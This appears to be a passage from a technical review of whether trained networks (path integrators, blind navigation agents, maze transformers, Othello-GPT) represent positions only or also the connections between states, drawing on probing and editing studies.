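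In a separate response to the critics, Sorscher's group argued that Gaussian targets could also produce grids with the right settings, and released code to show it. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) found that this code used a more complex network and produced square lattices. The lattices depended on dropout, which randomly silences units during training, here half of them at a time. With little or no dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network tracked its position just as well. Schaeffer and colleagues say they object to researchers choosing settings unrelated to path integration and then presenting grids as a natural result of it, not to tuning itself.

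Dorrell and Whittington consider the tuning interesting but not fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. They think the inhibitory surround is a more serious problem, since nobody has observed it in real place cells. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

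Even so, Dorrell and Whittington argue that the field largely agrees that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration and respects biological limits, such as low, nonnegative firing rates. They point out that theories without path integration can produce hexagonal patterns, but the lattices of different cells then point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. Several modules appear only when training stops rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Schaeffer's group later built networks that met these conditions and obtained several modules. With more neurons than positions, however, place cells are the best code whether or not the network has to path-integrate.

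The role of grid units in trained networks also remains unsettled. Dorrell and Whittington report studies in which networks similar to Sorscher and colleagues' could path-integrate without their grid units, because units with band-like patterns performed the computation. In the brain, by contrast, evidence suggests that grid cells themselves update the estimate of the animal's position.

These networks encode position because the task requires them to report it. The form of the code depends on the experimenter's choices, including the training target and the limits on activity. This fits Nayebi's theorem, which does not determine the form of an agent's memory states.

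### What a grid code leaves out

A grid code represents distance in open space. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, obtained hexagonal patterns with ordinary Gaussian place cells by making the code preserve short distances:

$$\lVert v(x+\Delta x) - v(x) \rVert \approx s\,\lVert \Delta x \rVert$$

Here $v(x)$ is the activity at position $x$, and $s$ is a constant. Every short step of the same length changes the activity by the same amount, whatever its direction. If someone builds a thin wall across the arena, the positions on either side of it keep almost the same code, even if the walk between them is now long.

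Path integration does little to make a network represent the wall. The network's input is the movement that actually took place, so if the agent pushes against a wall and stays still, the input is zero and the estimated position remains correct. In the ring-shaped corridor, a path integrator could track an agent perfectly, including its fall into the pit, without representing which steps are possible or that the gap is at cell 4.

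Some units in Cueva and Wei's networks responded to walls, and the lattices of real grid cells bend along the walls of trapezoidal rooms. Dorrell and Whittington describe one explanation for the bending, that animals use walls as landmarks to correct their estimate of position. A wall can serve as a landmark even if the brain doesn't record which places it separates.

In Banino and colleagues' mazes, an agent with something like the taxi model's goal compass could take a new shortcut by going through an open doorway that lies in the right direction, without having stored how the rooms connect. Taking a new shortcut is therefore better evidence of a geometric map than of a topological one.

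### The successor representation

Other codes do depend on walls. The successor representation gives the number of visits an agent can expect to make to each state in the future, counting later visits less. Let $P$ be the matrix of the agent's chances of moving from each state to each other state in one step under its current policy, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the discount for each further step. The successor representation is

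$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

Each row of $M$ corresponds to a starting state. Suppose there are three cells in a row, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step, and $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent that starts in cell 1 is in cell 2 after every odd number of steps, so the entry for cell 2 is $0.5 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.67$. After every even number of steps from two onwards, it is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3, which adds $(0.25 + 0.0625 + \dots)/2 = 0.17$ to the entry for each. The start adds 1 to the entry for cell 1, so the first row is 1.17, 0.67, 0.17.

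A wall between cells 2 and 3 changes the row to 1.33, 0.67, 0. No distance has changed, but the agent can no longer reach cell 3. The table compares these two cases with two others:

| Situation | From cell 1 to cells 1, 2 and 3 | From cell 3 to cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open row, random walk | 1.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Wall between cells 2 and 3 | 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 is a pit with no exit | 1.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 0 |
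| No wall, but the agent always turns back at cell 2 | 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.33 |

The successor representation can express one-way moves, which distances between activity patterns cannot. When cell 3 is a pit, the entry from cell 1 to cell 3 is 0.29 and the entry from cell 3 to cell 1 is 0.

However, the successor representation depends on the agent's habits as well as its environment. An agent that always turns back at cell 2 has the same first row as one that faces a wall there. If an agent always avoided a pit during training, the pit would look unreachable from every other cell, even though a single step could lead into it. A positive entry shows that the agent can reach a cell, but a zero may only mean that it doesn't go there.

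### From successor representations to grid patterns

In 2017, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that the hippocampus encodes a successor representation and that grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the states that is only rescaled when multiplied by $M$. In the open row, the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 1), a flat pattern and two waves of increasing frequency. In a large open room, the eigenvectors are two-dimensional waves, and setting their negative values to zero leaves regularly spaced bumps that look somewhat like a grid cell's firing spots.

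These eigenvectors reflect topology. With the wall in place, they can be written as (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so no pattern extends across the wall. For a random walk in which every move can be reversed, the number of independent eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue, $1/(1-\gamma)$, equals the number of separate regions. Here the wall raises that number from one to two.

Dorrell and Whittington review the proposal and find that it describes real grid cells poorly. Many of the eigenvectors form bands or shapeless blobs, especially in rooms that aren't square. Each modelled module contains only two cells, while a real one has roughly a thousand or more. The model also produces clean grids only when the agent wanders at random, whereas real grid cells keep their hexagonal pattern more reliably. The successor representation is therefore more useful as a theory of how a network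 could encode connections than as an explanation of grid cells.

### The topology of the code and of the arena

Sorscher and colleagues measured the topology of their networks' activity using persistent homology, a method that finds holes in a cloud of data points. As the simulated animal moved around the arena, the activity approximately traced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neuroscientists have found the same shape in recordings of real grid cells.

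The torus is evidence that the networks share a code with the brain, but it isn't the topology of the environment, because a torus has two independent loops and a square arena has none. The loops come from the repeating lattice. When an animal walks one full spacing along the lattice, the grid units return to their earlier activity, although the animal is somewhere new. If we inferred the arena's layout from the shape of this activity, we would conclude that walking far enough in a straight line leads back to the start.

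An open arena is also a poor place to test for topology, because nearby positions are always easy to reach from one another, so a code for distance and a code for connections would look much alike. To tell them apart, researchers would have to add or remove a wall while keeping all straight-line distances the same, then check whether the network's activity changes as the successor representation does. Networks trained only to path-integrate don't need to pass this test, but agents trained by reward to reach goals in mazes might, since they have to find their way around walls.

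## Whether agents trained only by reward build maps

A record of the walls can help an agent that earns reward by reaching places in a building, but the agent may also do well without one, for example by following each wall until it ends. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) investigated which of these happens in agents that sense only their own movement. These agents can avoid only the obstacles they remember or can infer.

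### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

The agents moved through virtual copies of real houses. On each trip, an agent started at a random point and received its goal as coordinates relative to the start, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It could step forward 25 cm, turn 10° to either side, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. At every step it also received its exact position and heading relative to the start. It therefore did not have to work out where it was, the problem behind most of the taxi model's errors, but it was not given the layout of the house.

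The network was an LSTM with a memory of 3,072 numbers, which started empty on each trip. Wijmans and colleagues trained it in 483 houses. The reward for a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ was

$$r_t = d(s_t) - d(s_{t+1}) - 0.001$$

where $d(s)$ is the length of the shortest walkable path from $s$ to the goal. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. The network had no map-like parts, and nothing in training asked it for a map. But the researchers computed $d$ from the true floor plan, so a step towards the goal in a straight line costs reward if it makes the remaining walk longer. The training signal therefore contained information about how the training houses were connected.

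In 18 new houses, with no reward to guide them, the agents reached the goal on 95.1% of trips. Wijmans and colleagues also measured path efficiency,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(l_i, d_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the shortest possible distance and $l_i$ is the distance the agent walked. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 50%.

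| Navigator | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Simple rule: head for the goal and follow any wall in the way, with advice on which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agents spent most of their time near walls, but they did better than the wall-following rule. They had no collision sensor, yet a linear probe on their memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had hit something. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy.

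Agents without memory almost never succeeded. When the researchers limited memory to the most recent steps, performance improved as the limit was raised to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking on average. Part of this effect may have arisen because the network had never been trained with a limited memory. Agents that were trained with one performed better under the limit, but even with 256 steps, the most the researchers had the resources to train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

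### The memory transplant

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's final memory into a second agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent had the same design and had learned in the training houses to use transplanted memories. It made the same trip in the same unfamiliar house with a path efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

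The memory accounts for 13 of the 22 percentage points of this gain. In two controls, the second agent received either an empty memory or one from an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same route. Both controls scored about 72%, which is 13 points below the agent with the trained memory but nine points above the first agent. About three of those nine points arise because the researchers dropped the trips on which the first agent had failed. The rest may come from how the second agent trained or started, such as its initial heading, which it took from the end of the first agent's trip. The untrained network's memory worked no better than an empty one, so the network had to learn to store something useful.

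The memory was just as useful for the return trip from the goal to the start. This suggests that it had spatial content, because a list of past moves would be harder to use in reverse. When the researchers also switched off the position signal, second agents with a transplanted memory could still complete many trips of up to 5 metres.

These results could come from a map of the house or from a record of one route with the detours removed. Wijmans and colleagues labelled the detours in 216 trips by hand and found that 62% of the trips contained at least one loop. The second agents cut out many of these loops. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, they walked through places it had never visited, which the researchers take as evidence that the memory supports inferences about unexplored space. But the second agents' paths were on average only 0.32 metres from the first agent's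 path on the outward trip and 0.55 metres on the return. The outward distance is little more than one step, so many of these shortcuts may have been cut corners rather than new connections between rooms.

### Decoded floor plans

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by its overlap with the true plan, the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. They did the same for an agent with a depth camera:

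| Agent | Measure | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera | Accuracy, averaged over free and blocked space | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The decoder could often draw a second wall parallel to one that a blind agent had followed, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a drawing of unvisited space depends on both the agent's memory and what the decoder learned during its own training about how houses usually look.

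A floor plan of this kind records free space. If it is accurate, it also shows which places are connected, because an agent can walk between neighbouring free spots. But with an overlap of about one third, a plan can easily lack a doorway or show a gap in a solid wall, and a single doorway hardly affects the score. So the experiment shows that the memory holds information about free space, but it doesn't measure how many of the connections between rooms an agent has recovered.

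### Where no map appeared

For agents with a depth camera, the evidence is mixed. The decoder drew better maps from trained memory than from untrained memory on only one of two measures. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing sign of a floor plan, even though these agents received depth images in addition to everything the blind agents received. The transplant test was uninformative because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path. The researchers point out that sighted agents may still keep a sparser record, such as a graph of connected places, and fill in the details by looking. A decoder trained to draw free space might miss such a graph.

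Even the blind agents remembered only part of their experience. A decoder could recover an agent's position 100 steps earlier to within about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres by chance, but it did worse for positions on detours. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents forget detours and keep what matters for reaching the goal. This helps explain the second agents' efficiency, but the memory also omits places the agent has visited, so a hazard passed on a detour could be missing from the map.

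The researchers also trained agents in a single house, using coordinates fixed to the building instead of relative to the start. These agents took almost perfectly efficient paths and didn't follow walls. They reached the goal on 100% of trips in their own house and 0% in others. An agent that always knows where it is in one building can learn the right move for each position and goal, so it doesn't need to remember anything about the current trip.

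Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that map-building emerges only when the learning problem has no "trivial" solutions. A camera lets an agent react to what it sees, and a single house lets it memorize routes. When an agent can do neither, remembering the layout may be its best option. If they are right, better sensors could leave an agent with a poorer map. The conjecture is consistent with Brooks's robots, which managed without maps. But the experiments don't isolate the cause of map-building. The sighted agent differed from the blind one in its network and training houses as well as its camera, and the single-house experiment changed the coordinates along with the number of houses.

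### How often the shortcut is open

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) varied the availability of an easier solution more directly. Agents had to find a hidden target at the end of a corridor in a small square arena. They could always enter the corridor at its far end. In a fraction $p$ of training episodes, they could also take a shortcut through an opening in the middle of the corridor wall.

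All the agents quickly learned the long way round. Those that trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes ended up using it about half the time when it was available, while those that trained with it open in at least 30% of episodes used it nearly every time. An agent with a dependable route can be slow to exploit a connection that it encounters only occasionally.

The agents' internal representation of position stabilized early in training, at about the time they mastered the long route. Shortcut use kept improving long afterwards, so it required more than a stable representation of position. As agents learned to use the shortcut, their activity before they reached the corridor also depended more on which entrance they were about to take. Single units were hard to interpret, but the recurrent layer as a whole encoded both the agent's location and its intended route.

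Opening the shortcut changes a connection without moving anything else, so it could reveal whether the network encodes connections. The network's activity changed when the shortcut opened, especially in agents that used it regularly. However, the closed shortcut was a pink wall in an otherwise white arena, so the activity may partly reflect whether the agent has seen something pink. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence that the network encodes connections.

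### When reward alone does not produce a position code

The blind agents received their position at every step, but the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) had to work it out themselves. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window of it. The grid contains lakes, predators and cows, whose herds shrink as the agent eats them. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum.

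The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches. They preferred patches where they had seen more cows, eaten less and met fewer predators. Linear decoders could recover an agent's past and future positions from the network's activity, up to 50 to 100 steps back or ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as memory and planning that emerge without an explicit world model.

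But the researchers had supplemented the reward with a second objective that trained the network to report its position relative to the start. When they removed this objective, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Here, reward alone didn't produce a position code that a linear decoder could read, even where one would have been useful. The agents didn't seem to need one in small arenas, as we would expect from Wijmans and colleagues' conjecture.

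Decoding future positions is also weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. The agents often went back to their starting point, and an agent near the edge of the arena can only move along it or inwards. A decoder given only the current position could therefore predict later movement fairly well. None of these tests measured whether the network had recorded which places were connected.

Agents trained only by reward can sometimes learn to represent their position. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), linear probes of a simulated drone's recurrent memory could recover the drone's position and its distance from the nearest other aircraft. This result, too, is about position. Robotics researchers often prefer not to rely on reward alone. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End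 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that standard recurrent networks are poor at combining views from different places, and adds a memory unit designed to do this. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) goes further and trains the memory of a maze-exploring legged robot to reconstruct the maze's layout.

### A real robot with a short horizon

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, analysed 262 trips by a physical robot with a camera, range sensors and estimates of its own position. They trained its network by reinforcement learning in simulation, with an added objective of reporting the goal's position relative to the robot. A probe could use the network's memory to draw the free space in a 3-by-3-metre square around the robot, and the drawings matched the real building well, including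 around doors and glass walls. The robot's sensors cover much of that square at any moment, so the drawings may reflect recent sensor readings more than a map built up over the trip.

Erasing the robot's memory every 30 seconds lowered its success rate from 100% to 85%, and erasing it every 3 seconds lowered the rate to 75%. The robot would lose its record of where it had been and get stuck. Each condition had no more than 20 trips, so the difference between 85% and 75% may be due to chance. The 100% figure also depended on clearing the memory, but only once, when the robot was within 2 metres of the goal. Without this, the robot succeeded on 40% of trips, which the researchers link to it stopping too early.

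A linear probe could also predict the robot's path over the next six seconds with an average error of about 0.77 metres, which suggests the memory contains a short-range plan. Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-range plans. They describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot tried routes that a person could see were blocked. It failed every time on one particularly difficult trip, where the route was much longer than the straight line to the goal and knowing how the building's spaces connect would have helped.

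### A map that the network does not search

*From Memories to Maps* gives the most detailed account of how a network uses the structure it represents, and comes closest to measuring connectivity. However, its transformer was trained by supervision to output the best action in each situation, and reward appeared only in its input. In each new environment, the transformer received a record of exploration it had not done itself, including any rewards found, and had to choose moves towards the reward. Its weights stayed fixed, so any learning about the new environment took place in its activity.

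The environments were 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes. The network identified each state by a list of ten random numbers, new in every environment. As it read more of the record, its internal patterns for the grid's states came to match the grid's layout, whether or not the record contained a reward. In the mazes, the match was weaker. The patterns formed a rough branching shape that mainly captured how deep each state was, and they were less precise for states at intermediate depths.

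In the grids, the network took a shorter route than the recorded one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. But every training grid had the same connections, so the network could have stored the layout in its weights and needed only to match observations to cells. This is closer to localization on a familiar map than to discovering a new one.

To test whether the network planned a path, the researchers blocked its access to recorded moves between its current state and the goal. A planner that searches for a route when it makes a choice needs those moves, but the network still chose correctly. In the grids, it instead computed the angle to the goal and moved in that direction, much like the taxi model's goal compass.

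This strategy could not work in the branching mazes, where the network relied on connections between states. Only 6 of a test maze's 127 states require a choice between left and right, and they all lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. From any other state, the best move is back towards the entrance. While reading the record, the network appears to have linked moves and marked the ones on that path. When it had to act, it checked whether its current state was on the path and, if not, moved back towards the entrance. So it used connectivity, but it worked out the route in advance and kept only what it needed to reach the reward.

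The network had also learned to infer reverse moves. If the record showed a step from one state to another, the network could use the reverse step even if the record did not include it. This inference was correct in its training environments, where an agent could always retrace its steps. In the ring-shaped corridor, it would add the false arrow from the pit back to cell 4. The mazes and houses in these studies contain few, if any, irreversible moves, unlike puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out.

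### The learning algorithm changes what the network keeps

Two networks trained by reward in the same maze can represent different things. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks that differed only in their final layers, and both learned to solve a maze with six successive forks. One used DQN, which learns how much future reward to expect from each action, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of the actions.

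The researchers compared two ways in which states can be alike. Two states share a policy if the best action is the same in both. They are structurally equivalent if some relabelling of states ($g$) and actions ($h$) turns one into the other without changing the task:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P(g(s') \mid g(s),h(a)), \qquad r(s,a) = r(g(s),h(a))$$

In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right cells are structurally equivalent because each is one step from the goal, even though the best action is "right" in the first and "up" in the second.

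DQN's internal patterns were similar for structurally equivalent states, while PPO's were similar for states with the same best action. These groupings overlap little. About 2.4% of state pairs were structurally equivalent and 30% shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also structurally equivalent. In a smaller maze, the researchers tested a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns expected reward like DQN but collects experience like PPO. It grouped states as DQN did, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

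These results concern the task's structure more directly than a position probe does. Structural equivalence preserves which states lead to which, so a network that merged equivalent states would hold a folded version of the state graph. But Halvagal and colleagues note that equivalent states in this maze also have the same expected reward, so DQN may have grouped states by distance from the goal without representing the connections between them. Grouping by best action discards more of the structure. In the corridor with the coin in cell 3, the best move is the same from cells 4 and 5, so a network like the PPO one might represent them alike, although only cell 4 has a gap leading to the pit.

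The researchers also trained networks on one Atari game and then another. Compared with networks that skipped the first game, DQN did at least as well in five of six pairings, while PPO did worse in five of six. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation in the scores, and DQN's score on Pong halved after training on Space Invaders. Halvagal and colleagues present the link between structure and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing it by training PPO to keep the structure.

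The blind agents, the foraging agents, the physical robot and the shortcut-taking agents all learned with PPO or a variant of it. Much of the evidence on reward-trained navigators therefore comes from the algorithm whose networks kept less of the maze's structure in Halvagal and colleagues' comparison. However, the networks in that comparison had no memory and saw the whole maze from above at every step. An agent that has to piece together its surroundings over time may need to keep more of that structure, whichever algorithm trains it.

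## Whether game and maze models represent connections or only positions

It is hard to list every connection in the houses and arenas that reward-trained navigators explore. But the rules of a board game fix every state and move, so researchers can check a network's internal record exactly. Most of this research uses Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves.

An Othello game starts with four discs in the centre of the board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A state is a board position and whose turn it is, and each legal move is an arrow from one state to another.

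Decoding the board from the network's activity identifies one state. A network could represent that state without representing the topology, which consists of the legal moves from that state and the board each move leads to.

### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares has its own token. The input does not indicate that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that discs change colour. In new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. When the researchers excluded all games starting with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

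Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong for more than 20% of squares at every layer. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong for only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The board has 64 squares, so a 1.7% error rate is about one wrong square per board.

To test whether the network uses this record, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, cutting the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the legal moves for these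 boards, so it seems to compute them from its record of the discs.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs more simply, as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the activity can stand for black throughout the game. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the relative labels, compared with about 75% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's represented colour by adding one vector to the activity at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

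### How much of the board the input gives away

A probe can predict much of an Othello board without any information about how discs change colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by training predictors on simple facts about the move list, such as who played on a square and how long ago. These predictors never computed a change of colour, yet they classified about 80% of squares correctly. Garg uses this figure as a floor and asks how much of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy a probe closes:

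$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 80% | 74% | none |
| Black, white, empty | non-linear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

Garg trained probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, which may explain why Garg's non-linear probe did worse than theirs. The linear black-and-white probe does worse than predictors that ignore changes of colour, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes those changes. The probe for the relative code provides much stronger evidence, because it gets nearly all the remaining squares right.

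Models with different network designs can learn Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained models from seven families, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2. With the full set of random games, all of them ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language gave no clear advantage and often made the models worse when they had fewer games to learn from.

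Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal states by learning a linear map from one model's states to another's, both with and without information about which states corresponded. The states matched closely, which they consider better evidence of a shared board layout than probes provide. But they compared the final layers, just before the network outputs its prediction. Models that have learned the same legal moves should have similar states there, whether or not they use a representation of the board to predict those moves.

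### From the board to the moves

The editing experiments give some evidence about connections, because each legal move connects one board state to another. When researchers change one disc in Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, its predictions change to fit the new board. Othello-GPT therefore computes which moves are possible, even in states it has never encountered.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the game's rules in the network's activity. They divided illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart.

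Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how much the network's activity changes from one turn to the next and compares the turns before and after a suspect move. Given a pair of moves, one illegal and one legal, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not edit the network's activity, so it remains unclear whether the network uses the information these probes detect.

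The network represents the effect of a move that has already happened. After each move, its record of the board changes to the correct new one. Nanda and colleagues also found a record of which discs the latest move had flipped. When they erased this record for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had kept its colour, with average errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49.

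The Othello network may not represent where the other legal moves would have led. Its training task requires only the list of legal moves, and it can compute how a move changes the board after that move appears as the next token. In the taxi model, by contrast, probes could read the next intersection even for turns the taxi didn't take. An equivalent Othello test would check whether a probe can read which discs each available move would flip before anyone plays it.

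Yuan and Søgaard's models had more trouble when asked for two moves at a time. After training on all the random games, their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%, far higher than single-move error rates of under 0.1% would produce over two moves. This test comes closer to measuring whether the models represent what follows from a move. However, it measures only outputs, so it can't show whether the models failed to represent the intermediate board or failed to use it.

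A network trained on championship games failed Vafa and colleagues' behavioural tests. Training on these games also makes the board harder to decode from the network. On a championship-trained network, Li and colleagues' non-linear probe got about six squares wrong per board (90.6% accuracy).

### Two sets of rules for one board

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a representation of the board is separable from the rules that connect one board to the next. They use "world model" to mean only a representation of the current state. They trained one transformer on an equal mix of standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, so the same sequence of moves can produce different boards in the two games.

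The network encoded boards from the standard game and the variant in largely the same way. Vectors from probes trained on standard boards could edit its representation of a variant board almost as well as vectors from probes trained on the variant. A small circuit in the middle layers determined which game's rules affected the prediction. This circuit was most active for squares whose contents would differ between the games.

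Many move sequences are legal in both standard Othello and the variant. Chawla and colleagues gave the network such sequences and measured the probability it assigned to next moves that are legal in only one of the games. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 48% of this probability. Pushing the circuit's activity towards standard Othello raised their share to 68%, and pushing it towards the variant lowered it to 1%. A control edit to a different component had no effect.

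A researcher who found only the shared board code would not know which transitions between positions the network represents. Two networks could encode positions identically and still represent different state graphs, or one network could switch between two graphs.

Training frequency also affected which boards the network represented. In another mixture, the second game had very different rules, and random games of it almost never produced a long move sequence that was also legal in standard Othello. On such sequences, a probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate, but a probe for the second game's board was only 67% accurate. The network had largely dropped the second game's interpretation of these moves, which was possible but rare in training. Steering the network towards the second game in an early layer raised the accuracy for that game's board to 77%.

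### A board computed by many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, which affects what it means for the network to represent connections. A person would start with the opening position and update it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot do this for a whole game in a single pass, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers and up to 59 moves to process.

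Many small rules working in parallel could do this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work, a neuron that responds when someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. This rule is often right, but it doesn't check who owned those discs. If A4 was legal because it trapped discs along a diagonal, the row may be unchanged, and other parts of the network would have to correct the mistake.

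Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activity from the board, the latest move and the discs that move had flipped. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

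The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced the rule-like neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons. They then silenced the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, this cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal.

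The evidence supports local rules as part of the explanation, but more than half the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule well, and silencing the relevant neurons often left the move's probability fairly high. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other prediction mechanisms. They cite a study that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next without using such rules. Their decision trees received the true board as input, so the trees are better suited to explaining how the network uses a board than how it computes one.

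The model may apply some rules without using the full board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then and most are likely to be legal moves, so a simpler check may be enough. However, editing the model's representation of the board late in the game changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as earlier in the game, so the board still matters.

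A network that uses local rules may still represent the connections between states. Othello has far too many states for a network to store each connection separately, but a rule about a pattern of three or four squares covers every state that contains that pattern. The connections are then implicit in what the rules compute, and there may be no stored graph for a probe to find. If no rule handled a rare pattern properly, the network could be wrong in every state that contained it and still have high average accuracy.

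### The layout of squares is not the layout of states

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found more structure in Othello-GPT's code. Instead of training separate probes for all 64 squares, they trained one probe that combines a vector for each square with a vector for each possible content. Its score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

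$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

where $r_s$ is the vector for the square, $f_c$ is the vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and $B$ is a matrix computed from the network's current activity. The probe was about 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters as the separate linear probes, and edits based on it changed the predicted moves almost without error.

The learned vectors for the squares form a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board. This is real spatial structure, though Li and colleagues had found that even probes on an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the grid. However, the state graph links boards that are one move apart, and the surface shows only which squares are neighbours. Two boards that differ in the colour of a single disc can have almost the same code even when no sequence of moves leads from one to the other.

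Othello's state graph is also unusual because players never remove a disc. No board can recur after a move, so the graph has no loops and every move is irreversible. A network trained on Othello therefore never has to distinguish moves that can be undone from moves that can't. We can't infer from how accurately it represents the board whether a network in the ring-shaped corridor would represent the pit correctly.

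### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers have found similar representations of the board in models trained on chess. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen as an example. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how such a model could compute its board representation. These studies also concern the current state of the board.

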